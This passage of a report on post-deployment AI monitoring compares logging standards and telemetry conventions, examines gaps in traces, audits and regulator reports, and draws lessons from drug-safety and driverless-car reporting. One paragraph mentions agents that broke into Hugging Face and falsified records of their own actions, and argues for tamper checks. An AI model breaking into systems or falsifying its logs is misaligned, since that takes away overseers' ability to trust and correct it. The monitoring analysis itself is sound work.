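According to VDE, the required information includes what went wrong, how severe it was, and what happened next, such as retries, fallbacks, messages to users and recovery. An airline that recorded this information could calculate both the 12.5% and the 2.0% in the example.

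However, the draft does not impose a fixed format, and the example data structure in its annex is optional. Developers choose which events to log according to risk, and must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. This freedom is reasonable because, as the introduction explains, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. But it also means that two companies can both follow the standard and produce logs that nobody can combine.

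The draft's list of definitions is also incomplete. It leaves out "event" and "drift", even though model drift is one of the draft's triggers. The draft defines monitoring as "ongoing observation and assessment" of a system's behaviour, outputs and context to detect relevant events. This is narrower than NIST's definition, which includes one-off studies.

**prEN 18229-1**, the second draft, is also from CEN-CENELEC and follows Article 12 much more closely. It sorts the events to log by purpose, with separate lists for hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring of operation. Its general examples include changes in prediction accuracy, security status, data quality and sensor readings. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its requirements.

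The draft explains that "traceability" under Article 12 requires logs detailed enough for an authority or the developer to reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose a bank uses a score meant for personal loans to assess small businesses. A log of scores and times would not reveal this, but one that also recorded the type of application would.

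How much the developer must do depends on the possible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the developer must arrange for the logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a system that reads medical scans, that might be years, because a missed tumour can take that long to show. "Harm" here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. The OECD's definition of an incident also covers financial loss.

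OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI specify exact names, which the two formal drafts avoid doing. They cover calls to models, agents and tools, and include names for the model requested, the model that replied, the tokens used and the reasons a response ended. They also define a standard event for evaluation results, so the airline could attach a reviewer's verdict to the trace of a refund. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that the conventions provide a place for the score but do not perform the evaluation.

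The conventions are still unstable. In its conventions for agents, OpenTelemetry marks every field that begins with `gen_ai.` as "Development", which means that it may change. It marks a few general fields, including `error.type` and `server.address`, as stable. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there as of 21 August.

Some names have already changed. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a list of the revisions up to version 1.41 by Greptime (2026), a database company. OpenTelemetry advises that tools built for version 1.36 or earlier keep sending the old names unless a user asks for the new ones. This avoids breaking existing dashboards, but it also means two companies using OpenTelemetry can store the supplier's name in different fields.

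The table compares the three schemas.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | prEN 18229-1 (draft) | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems of any kind | AI systems of any kind, with Article 12 in mind | Generative AI and agents |
| Exact field names | No, only an optional example | No, it lists events | Yes, but unstable |
| Failures and retries | Both | Relies on ISO/IEC 24970 | Failures, but not errors that a retry resolved within an operation |
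| Model names and token counts | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Named fields |
| Drift, bias and attacks | Triggers for an entry | Changes in accuracy, data quality and security | Only as results of a separate evaluation |
| Human intervention | A trigger for an entry | Includes the reviewers of biometric matches | Not among the predefined operations for agents |
| How long to keep logs | Long-term only where law or regulation requires it | Long enough to trace irreversible harm | Not covered |

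The schemas overlap most on times, components and failed operations, and otherwise mostly complement each other. A log that uses only OpenTelemetry's names could omit the loan officer who overrode a score. Following only the formal drafts could make it impossible to combine the log with a supplier's. A developer that wants to comply with Article 12 and compare its records with other companies' will probably have to use both kinds of schema and decide for itself which OpenTelemetry field corresponds to each required item.

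### Where recording breaks down

A trace stays whole only if each system passes the trace's identifier to the next, and different companies may run those systems. The airline's agent might call a model through a reseller, which forwards the request to a cloud company, while a payment firm runs the tools. If the reseller drops the identifier, the airline and the cloud company each have a record of the request, but nothing connects the two records. Groves notes that a single layer that does not follow the conventions breaks the whole trace. If a request passes through five systems, and each independently handles the identifier correctly 90% of the time, only 59% of traces will be complete.

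The record may also name the wrong company. Many suppliers let customers reach their models through software written for OpenAI's models, so the recording software may enter `openai` for another company's model. OpenTelemetry warns that the supplier field reflects the recording software's "best knowledge" and may be wrong. It suggests checking the model names and server address, which helps only if the reseller reports them accurately.

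OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes the software frameworks for building agents as a "fragmented landscape", in which some record their own activity and others need additional tools to do so. Developers must do separate work to record each new framework's activity, and must repeat some of it when the framework changes. Many companies write their own recording code instead. Groves found that the quality of this code ranges from perfect to "wildly off", with token counts recorded under invented names.

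Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The operator's software controls where telemetry is sent, so the developer normally receives none. If 200 companies run the model, nobody has a combined record like the one the credit-scoring company used to spot a fault that a single bank would have missed.

Combining the companies' logs afterwards would be difficult even if all of them agreed to share. OpenTelemetry recommends that a company that has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on its own data) record a more specific name than the original model's. This helps the company distinguish its version from others, but the 200 logs might then contain 200 model names, and an investigator would need another source to learn that all the versions came from the same model.

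**Agents without stable identifiers.** OpenTelemetry's conventions require a unique identifier for an agent only "if applicable", and a name or version only if the application supplies one. Names are free text, so two companies can both have an agent called Refunds. Identifiers can also change too often. Suppose the airline starts a new copy of its agent for each of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example. If all the copies share an identifier, the record shows one agent that failed to give a correct decision in 7% of cases. If each copy gets its own, the record shows 1,000 agents that handled one request each, 70 of which failed, so nobody could calculate an agent's failure rate or notice that it was rising.

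The opposite problem is an identifier that stays the same while the agent changes. If the airline replaces the model and rewrites the instructions but keeps the identifier and leaves the version blank, the record will show one agent whose failure rate jumped. An investigator could mistake this for drift in passengers' requests.

Even with a stable identifier, the rest of the record could be false. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, falsified some records of their own actions. ISO/IEC 24970 allows the logging component to be outside the AI system and lists checks for tampering as a possible part of logging. Both seem necessary when an agent can write to its own logs, because otherwise the airline would be relying on records the agent could have altered.

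## What inconsistent practice costs developers, auditors and regulators

Companies differ at every level of monitoring, from what they count as drift to which fields they log. There is little evidence of what these differences cost, though practitioners often describe them as costly. A survey of 91 practitioners, a set of focus groups and a review of 94 publications record the problems people mention, and the first two also record some delays. None of the three estimates the cost of the inconsistency itself or compares companies that share definitions with companies that do not.

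### What developers and deployers report

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning. The researchers recruited 63 through social media, mostly by direct message on LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The largest groups lived in Pakistan (35%), Australia (23%) and the United States (20%). About half had no more than three years' experience with machine learning systems. Two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the results probably describe small teams better than large AI companies.

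Of the respondents, 77% monitored their live systems: 47% mainly with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found that most models in live use had no monitoring at all. The results are compatible because the 77% is a share of respondents rather than models, so it includes anyone who monitors even one model out of ten.

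The time it takes to find and fix a problem is the closest available measure of the effect of inconsistent practice. Sixty per cent of respondents estimated that they needed two days or less, and 39% estimated three days or longer, including 12% who put it at more than a week. If an assistant makes 1,000 decisions a day and its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, each day of delay adds 100 wrong decisions, so a two-day repair adds 200 and a ten-day repair adds 1,000. The respondents' estimates cover the whole process, so they don't show how much of the delay came from unclear definitions and how much from other work, such as retraining a model.

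The survey also asked people who monitored AI systems what they found difficult. Only 34% of the participants, about 31 people, answered. Extra work and expense made up 40% of the difficulties they described, setting up monitors 31%, connecting them to existing systems 21%, and poor or missing data 8%. Common standards might help with setting up and connecting monitors. They would help less with the problem raised by one respondent, who wrote that "generic monitors are not feasible" for a system that answers questions from a company's documents, because good answers vary so much between fields.

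Many teams build their own tools. Leest and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones. The figure doesn't separate the two groups, so it cannot show how many companies paid to build tools they might have bought. Buying a tool may still leave parts of a system unmonitored. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* lists 60 tools and divides an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent built on it, the infrastructure, and the business application. No tool or study in the review covers all five layers, and only five tools cover four. A company that wants complete coverage has to combine at least two tools and make their records match.

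In the focus groups, two teams described what happened when records did not match. One spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the way source data entered the system. The other discovered only after some months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. These problems were real, but each account relies on one team's recollection. In both cases, the missing link between records was inside the company's own systems. Five of the seven groups had no systematic overview of how their data and models depended on one another, and an industry-wide glossary would not have provided one.

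People in the same company can also disagree about what "correct" means. In two of the sessions Leest and colleagues held, data scientists judged a model by whether its predictions matched the true frequency of an event, while business staff judged it by whether it triggered the number of actions they wanted. Suppose 10% of transactions are suspicious and the company has staff to check 5%. The data scientists would consider a model that flags 10% accurate, but the business staff would consider it faulty because it flags twice as many transactions as they can check. Until they agree on a definition, they will interpret a fall in "correctness" on a dashboard differently.

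Thresholds cause trouble because practitioners have no accepted way to derive them. One rule in the focus-group study requires the share of positive predictions to stay between 4% and 6%. If the true share is 5% and the system makes 400 predictions a day, chance alone will push the daily figure outside those limits on about three days in ten. With 10,000 predictions a day, it will almost never do so. The same rule can therefore work well at one company but produce frequent false alarms at another. The review found 15 sources that report difficulty with thresholds or the quality of alerts, and 19 that offer some help, such as thresholds that adjust automatically. It lists a principled way to balance missed failures against false alarms as an open problem.

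False alarms soon outnumber real ones. A team that runs 200 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will get about 60 false alarms a month. If one real fault occurs in that time, only one alarm in 61 is real. One team in the focus groups reduced the problem by acting only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in predictions. If the 200 checks were grouped into 100 independent pairs, with the two checks in each pair also independent of each other, a false alarm would occur about once in 100 days. Signals tend to move together in practice, so the gain would be smaller, and the team would miss faults that affect only one signal.

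How often to check is equally unsettled. The review found scheduled, real-time and mixed monitoring for every family of AI system. Scheduled checks were more prominent for traditional models, and real-time checks for generative AI. Words such as "continuous" set no interval, so two systems described the same way can be checked at very different rates. If the assistant's accuracy falls at a random moment between checks, a weekly check will come after an average of 350 extra wrong decisions, and a quarterly check after about 4,500.

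Only nine of the 94 sources report the absence of standards as a challenge, compared with 31 for tracing the cause of a fault and 30 for gaps in skills or organisation. Two sources offer remedies for the lack of standards, such as checklists, but these are partial. The counts are a weak guide to importance, because 39 of the sources are websites for monitoring tools, and sellers have a reason to mention problems that their products solve. The survey and the review are also not independent, because Naveed led both. Still, the counts suggest that practitioners regard missing standards as one problem among many.

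*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* records a claim by Sentry, a software company, that its product makes resolving incidents 20–30% faster. The paper classes such claims as lacking a formal evaluation. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures the benefit of having a tool, not the harm from inconsistent practice, because a company could get that benefit without agreeing with anyone else about definitions.

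### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor of AI monitoring often has only the client's own metrics and thresholds to judge against. A financial auditor, by contrast, can state whether a company has reported its revenue correctly, because accounting rules define revenue and investors can look up the same rules.

Suppose two insurers use the same system to decide claims, and staff at each recheck a monthly sample. The first insurer's policy is to investigate if more than 4% of the decisions are wrong, while the second's threshold is 8%. Both find that 6% are wrong, and neither investigates. An auditor who applies each company's own policy must fail the first and pass the second, although both had the same results and responded in the same way. The first insurer could pass next year by raising its threshold to 8%, so audits of this kind reward companies for setting lax thresholds.

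The table shows how the possible conclusions change as more of the criteria become common. It assumes that the auditor can see the records.

| Question | Client's own metrics and thresholds | Common metrics, client's own thresholds | Common metrics and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the client follow its own policy? | Yes, the auditor can tell | Yes | Yes |
| Did it calculate its figures as described? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
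| Does its system do better than another client's? | No | Yes, if both handle similar cases | Yes, if both handle similar cases |
| Is the system good enough? | Only in the auditor's own opinion | Only in the auditor's own opinion | Yes, if the threshold is well chosen |

Agreed metrics would be enough for an auditor to compare the two insurers, but someone would still have to decide how many wrong decisions policyholders should tolerate, and so whether 6% is acceptable.

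Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to supply criteria that an outsider could apply in any organisation. They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they use "audit" for a check that looks mainly at a system's results, usually after release and often to find violations, while assurance also examines how people built and ran the system, can begin at the idea stage, and aims at improvement. Others use "audit" for both, as the researchers acknowledge, so the terms for checking AI systems are about as unsettled as those for monitoring them.

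Their prototype starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring. The assessor interviews these people, collects data, code and documents, and then rates each aspect of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate ratings for process and outcome. The overall result is one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a client cannot get a better grade by withholding its records. The other three range from failing to meet baseline expectations to meeting the best current practice.

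The researchers derived these expectations from earlier tools, published work and their own experience. This gives every client the same criteria, but they reflect one team's judgement, and some are loosely worded. For instance, an outcome on whether a system suits the organisation is basic if the system follows "some" existing best practices and intermediate if it follows "most" of them, so two careful assessors could easily give different ratings. Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues consulted thought errors could arise, partly from inconsistent judgement between assessors.

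The early tests were small. The team tried the prototype on a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency. The firm had already withdrawn its tool and the agency was still testing its own, so neither test covered monitoring of a system in live use. The team also used the first case to revise the prototype.

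The interviews did find serious problems. The firm had built its tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A future user of the housing tool wanted to know how it would affect people, but had no way to find out. An assessor with a different checklist might have found the same things, and the tests included no comparison that could rule this out. The team collected no data on either system's performance, so the half of the method that rates outcomes remains largely untested. (The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that helped to fund the research, as did NIST.)

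The experts and interviewees described existing standards as internal, improvised or specific to one project. One expert valued the prototype because it promotes "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". Other experts found it too general, or less suited to general-purpose AI. Participants understood words such as "harm", "data" and even "AI system" differently depending on their field. One lawyer at a car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business better. Common criteria would make outside assessments more informative, but a company that expects an unfavourable result might avoid them for that reason.

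### Why regulators cannot combine the reports

Regulators depend on common definitions more than anyone else because they need to compare many companies. Suppose three suppliers of tools that look for tumours in scans each report their "serious errors" for the year. Supplier A counts every tumour that its tool missed and a doctor later found, and reports 40 in 10,000 scans. Supplier B counts only the misses that changed a patient's treatment, and reports 12 in 10,000. Supplier C reports five complaints and does not know how many scans its customers ran.

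A regulator might rank B above A even if A is better on both definitions. This would be the case if B's tool missed 60 tumours in all and eight of A's 40 misses changed a patient's treatment. Pooling the two reports would not help, because the combined rate of 52 errors in 20,000 scans, or 0.26%, matches neither the true rate for all missed tumours (0.5%) nor the rate for those that changed treatment (0.1%). C's five complaints cannot be converted to a rate without the number of scans, and public counts of AI incidents have the same gap.

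The regulator could correct for differing definitions if the suppliers handed over each case with enough detail to reclassify it. It cannot do this from totals alone, so disagreement over definitions is a bigger problem for a regulator than for the companies that hold the underlying records.

A much-quoted figure about medical AI shows how meanings can shift even between researchers. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "include a post-deployment surveillance plan". The figure comes from Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues' *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, published in October 2024, which covered 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. But that study counted the approvals whose public documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after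 release, which was about 62 devices. A manufacturer that planned to review complaints every month would have a surveillance plan but no prospective study.

The 9% figure also reflects only what the documents mention. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it, and others may have announced a study and never finished it. Since the FDA orders formal postmarket surveillance only for particular devices, the manufacturers of the other 91% had not necessarily broken any rule. The finding is good evidence that the public record rarely shows how manufacturers will check a device after sale, but weak evidence that only 9% of devices are monitored at all.

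Reports of harm have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Manufacturers or users had reported adverse events for 5.2% of them, and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than for devices without AI cleared through the same route. AI devices may be safer, but people may also be less likely to notice or report their failures. The FDA's published clearance summaries offer little help in deciding between these explanations, because only 6.1% of devices had any safety risks reported in them.

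Problems with AI medical devices may be under-reported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined reports on 823 devices in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. Much of the information was missing, and what remained was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The database did not capture the most important risks of AI devices, such as training data that does not represent the patients a model will serve. A form designed for hardware faults has no obvious place to record that a model works less well on older patients. The study therefore recommends both improving the database and finding forms of surveillance that do not depend on reports of individual events.

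Hospitals that monitor their AI can still produce results that nobody can compare. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The six combine three measures of performance with two sources of data: ordinary records and data from deliberate interventions. The choice affects how soon a monitor detects a decline and what assumptions its result depends on. If two hospitals choose differently and both report "no decline", a regulator cannot assume that they have ruled out the same thing. A review of healthcare monitoring by Andersen and colleagues, summarised in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found little empirical evidence or practical guidance to help hospitals choose.

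In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should combine the data they receive on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider impacts follow. Each kind of data is hard to interpret alone. A rise in incidents at schools could mean that a product has become more dangerous or that more pupils use it, and data on use is needed to tell which.

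The argument is convincing, but linking data makes common categories more important. Suppose a government's register contains 30 incidents at schools, and its survey of AI use counts three million users in "education". Dividing the incidents by the users gives ten incidents per million users. If the survey included universities and only one million of the users were at schools, the true rate would be 30 per million. The linked figure would be too low by a factor of three, even though it would look more reliable than the raw count.

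### Which costs common definitions would remove

Common definitions would not necessarily end these costs. The table sorts the main ones by how much a shared vocabulary would help. The sorting is a judgement that no experiment has tested.

| Cost | Would common definitions remove it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that regulators cannot pool or rank | Largely | Numbers of uses, and details of the cases |
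| Audits that reward easy targets | Only partly | Agreed minimum results |
| Work to connect different tools | Partly | Suppliers that adopt the same fields and formats |
| Slow tracing of faults | Partly, if systems share identifiers | Links between records, and staff who can investigate |
| False alarms | Slightly | Thresholds suited to each system's volume and risks |
| Missing correct answers | No | Money and staff to check outputs |
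| Devices with no surveillance | No | A legal duty, or customers who insist on it |

The literature review gives a rough indication of how much inconsistent practice affects developers. Its counts for the 19 challenges total 251 mentions. The two challenges most directly about standardisation, the absence of standards and the difficulty of connecting tools, account for 16 of these, or 6%. Including thresholds and alerts raises the share to 12%. These figures probably understate how much standards could help, because the shared trace identifiers that the review recommends for speeding up the tracing of faults, the most frequently reported challenge, also depend on common rules. Developers would still need someone with the time and authority to act on a trace, and 30 sources report gaps in those areas.

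Missing data can also undo the benefit of a common definition. Suppose two hospitals use the same definition of a missed diagnosis and the same formula for the rate, and the AI system at each misses 20 diagnoses per 1,000 patients. One hospital follows up 90% of its patients and finds 18 of the misses. The other follows up 30% and finds six. The first hospital's system appears three times as dangerous because the hospital followed up more patients. A regulator would need to know the follow-up rates to correct for this, so a useful standard would have to require hospitals to report them.

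Incentives are harder to fix than definitions. The hospital with thorough follow-up pays more for its monitoring and gets a worse published figure, and the insurer with the strict threshold fails its audit. If regulators published rankings based on the common definition alone, both would have a reason to monitor less thoroughly.

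## What standard definitions did for medicine safety and driverless-car reporting

Medicine safety and driverless-car reporting have both had the kind of common definitions that AI monitoring lacks. Drug regulators and manufacturers have shared a vocabulary for side effects since the 1990s, and they use it to find dangers that a single hospital would probably miss. From 2014, California required companies testing driverless cars to report "disengagements", but it replaced the measure in 2026 because it revealed little about safety. Both the vocabulary and the disengagement measure were officially defined, so a definition alone cannot explain why only the vocabulary lasted.

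### Medicines: separating the event from its cause

The main text on medicine safety is E2A, a 1994 guideline that is still in force. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers. The guideline aims to develop standard definitions for safety reporting and gives guidance on rapid reports during trials, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2A Clinical safety data management*.

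An *adverse event* is any unfavourable and unintended sign, symptom or disease "temporally associated" with the use of a medicine, "whether or not related" to it, in the wording reproduced by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A patient who starts a new drug on Monday and breaks a leg on Tuesday has had an adverse event. In a trial, an event counts as an *adverse reaction* only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

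An event is *serious* if it causes death, threatens life, puts the patient in hospital or keeps them there longer, or results in lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also classify other medically important events as serious. "Serious" describes the outcome, while "severe" describes the intensity, so a severe headache is usually not serious.

These terms let a nurse record what happened without first deciding why it happened. But most definitions of an AI incident require that the AI system led to the harm, so the person reporting it has to judge the cause.

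Definitions for medicines are not entirely uniform either. Under E2A, a harmful response at any dose during a trial counts as an adverse reaction. For medicines on sale, ACRP's glossary entry *Adverse Drug Reaction (ADR)*, which cites E2A, covers only responses at "doses normally used in humans". A harmful response to an overdose could therefore be an adverse reaction in a trial but not after approval. ICH also has a separate guideline for marketed medicines, *Post-Approval Safety Data*, with its own entries for both terms.

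E2A specifies which events to report but not what to call them. One doctor may write "felt queasy" where another writes "nausea", and a computer that counts exact words would treat these as different problems. Companies and regulators therefore code reports with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Its lowest level has more than 80,000 terms, close to the words people use. Each belongs to a "preferred term", and preferred terms belong to broader groups, the broadest of which are 27 classes based mostly on parts of the body. "Feeling queasy" is grouped under "Nausea", which comes under gastrointestinal disorders. An organisation working for ICH maintains the dictionary, considers users' requests for new terms and publishes a new version twice a year.

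### How pooled reports reveal a danger

Once reports have common codes, regulators can look for an event that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This method is known as disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about a hypothetical drug X:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
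| All other drugs | c = 990 | d = 98,010 | 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds that a report about drug X mentions liver failure with the same odds for all other drugs:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 960) / (990 / 98,010) ≈ 4.1

The 95% confidence interval shows how much chance might have affected the result:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] ≈ 3.0 to 5.7

A common rule is to flag a drug for investigation if there are at least three reports and the lower limit is above 1. Drug X easily meets both conditions.

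The ratio is a reason to start a proper study, but it does not mean that drug X makes liver failure four times as likely. Doctors might prescribe the drug mainly to people who already have liver disease, or report its side effects more carefully because it is new. The ratio is practical because researchers can calculate it without knowing how many people took the drug, using reports about other drugs as the comparison.

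In July 1999, 15 reports of intussusception, in which an infant's bowel folds into itself, were enough for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to recommend suspending a new rotavirus vaccine. Later studies confirmed the link. MedDRA was only just coming into use, and doctors already had a precise name for the condition, so the case is better evidence for pooling reports than for a shared dictionary.

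### What the medical vocabulary left unsolved

Common terms did not solve under-reporting. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%. If 94% of cases went unreported in the example, the 40 reports about drug X would represent roughly 670 cases of liver failure.

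Under-reporting distorts the ratio little if it affects every drug and event equally, because the effects cancel out, but it distorts the ratio more if it is uneven. If a newspaper story about drug X leads doctors to report twice as many of its liver failures, the number of reports rises from 40 to 80 and the ratio from 4.1 to about 8.3, although no more patients have become ill.

Coders also disagree about which codes to assign. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 12 studies, only one of which had measured agreement between coders. In that study, two coders differed on 12% of the codes. According to the review, MedDRA's many narrow terms can also make a danger harder to detect, because reports of the same problem end up under several codes.

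The effect again depends on whether the problem affects all companies equally. If the maker of drug X codes 30 of its 40 liver failures under a vaguer term, such as "liver disorder", and other companies do not, the ratio falls to 1.0 and the warning disappears. If every company codes three quarters of its liver failures this way, the ratio stays at about 4.0, but the interval widens to between 2.1 and 7.6. A shared dictionary therefore helps most when companies apply it the same way.

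### California's disengagement reports

California's rules on driverless cars required companies to report disengagements, which are harder to observe than liver failure. The 2022 version of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology fails or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, a deactivation counts if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires it. Companies had to file annual reports giving the location of each disengagement, its cause in plain language and who initiated it, as well as the miles each car had driven autonomously.

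The word "requires" is open to interpretation. Suppose a car approaches a badly parked van and the test driver takes over as a precaution. One company might count this as a disengagement. Another might replay the scene in a simulator, conclude that the car would have steered round the van, and leave it out. Both could defend their decision under the definition. Google described a procedure of this kind in its first report, which covered the period up to November 2015. It used the procedure because its drivers took over many times a day for reasons unrelated to safety. It reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles.

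The state's own accounts of the rule differ too. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old reporting duty as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Under that description, both companies should have reported the van. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), a commentary, called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams reported different things.

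People still used the figures to rank companies, partly because they had little other data. Claims Journal (2020) reported that companies questioned the data's value, but also that the data were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. The table gives figures for December 2024 to November 2025, compiled by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

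| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog misread an average as a maximum when it concluded that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". If disengagements happened at random, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

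The ranking is fragile. Zoox would have ranked below Waymo if it had counted just 44 more events in its 1.2 million miles, even though it appears to be three times as good and the gap is too large to be due to chance. There is no evidence that Zoox left any events out, but readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the two companies applied the same test. Even the thirtyfold gap between Waymo and Nuro is not conclusive, because a company that counts every precaution can report many times as many disengagements as one that does not.

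Comparing a company with its own past is somewhat more reliable than comparing it with other companies. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year, which would be a bad sign if it had kept the same criteria and tested on similar roads. But it might equally have moved to busier city streets, where a mile counts the same as one on an empty road.

The reports also omitted much of the driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says they exclude simulations, private roads, tests in other states and all operations under deployment permits, which companies need to go beyond testing. It adds that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Using the reports to rank companies also gives those companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, which could make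 testing more dangerous.

### What California put in their place

The 2026 rules replace disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures, along with wider collision reporting and data on miles travelled. The DMV says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with routine decisions. The industry had opposed expanding those reports, arguing that other measures were more closely related to safety.

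Hard braking has the most precise definition. Under the DMV's February 2026 definition, an event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. On such a road, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second qualifies because it slows by exactly 3 metres per second. Two companies with accurate sensors should agree on whether an event counts without having to judge what safety "required".

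This precise definition does not cover why a car braked. A car that stops hard because a child has run into the road may have responded correctly, but it is counted the same way as a car that brakes for a shadow. The state dropped a proposal to require companies applying for a driverless permit to describe the causes of each braking event, because this would have taken too much manual work. The definition also excludes hard braking on streets with a 25 mph limit.

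Identifying a system failure still involves judgement. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the rules, defines a failure as a malfunction that stops the system from "reliably performing" its share of the driving for a sustained period, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". During tests with a driver, companies report a failure when the driver takes over in response to it. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, but two engineers could still disagree about whether the system had been performing reliably.

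The new rules do more to standardise the records. The California DMV's final text requires companies applying for a driverless permit to submit miles, system failures, collisions and braking events on set electronic templates, which come with a dictionary of field names, formats and units. Applicants must also describe what contributed to each system failure, which could help the state spot companies that interpret the term unusually.

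### The federal count of crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) based its reporting requirement on crashes, which outsiders can often observe. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which can perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible. The levels come from a standard maintained by SAE International, an engineering society, and California's rules use the same standard.

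NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post.

Two other definitions close loopholes. The system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it, so a company cannot exclude a crash because the software switched off one second earlier. "Notice" includes unverified information from any source, such as a customer's complaint or a news story, so a company cannot delay the deadline by waiting for its own investigation.

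The current thresholds, in force since 16 June 2025, depend on the type of system:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within five days | Not reportable |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | Not reportable |
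| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | Not reportable |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | Not reportable | Not reportable |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, prepared in 2026 to extend the order, explain how the requirements changed. The earlier version required companies to report every crash involving an automated driving system, and to report the most serious within one day. It also covered Level 2 crashes that ended with a tow-away. NHTSA relaxed the one-day limit because it often did not follow up for several days. It estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319 under the previous version, although part of the reduction comes from better estimates and more experienced staff.

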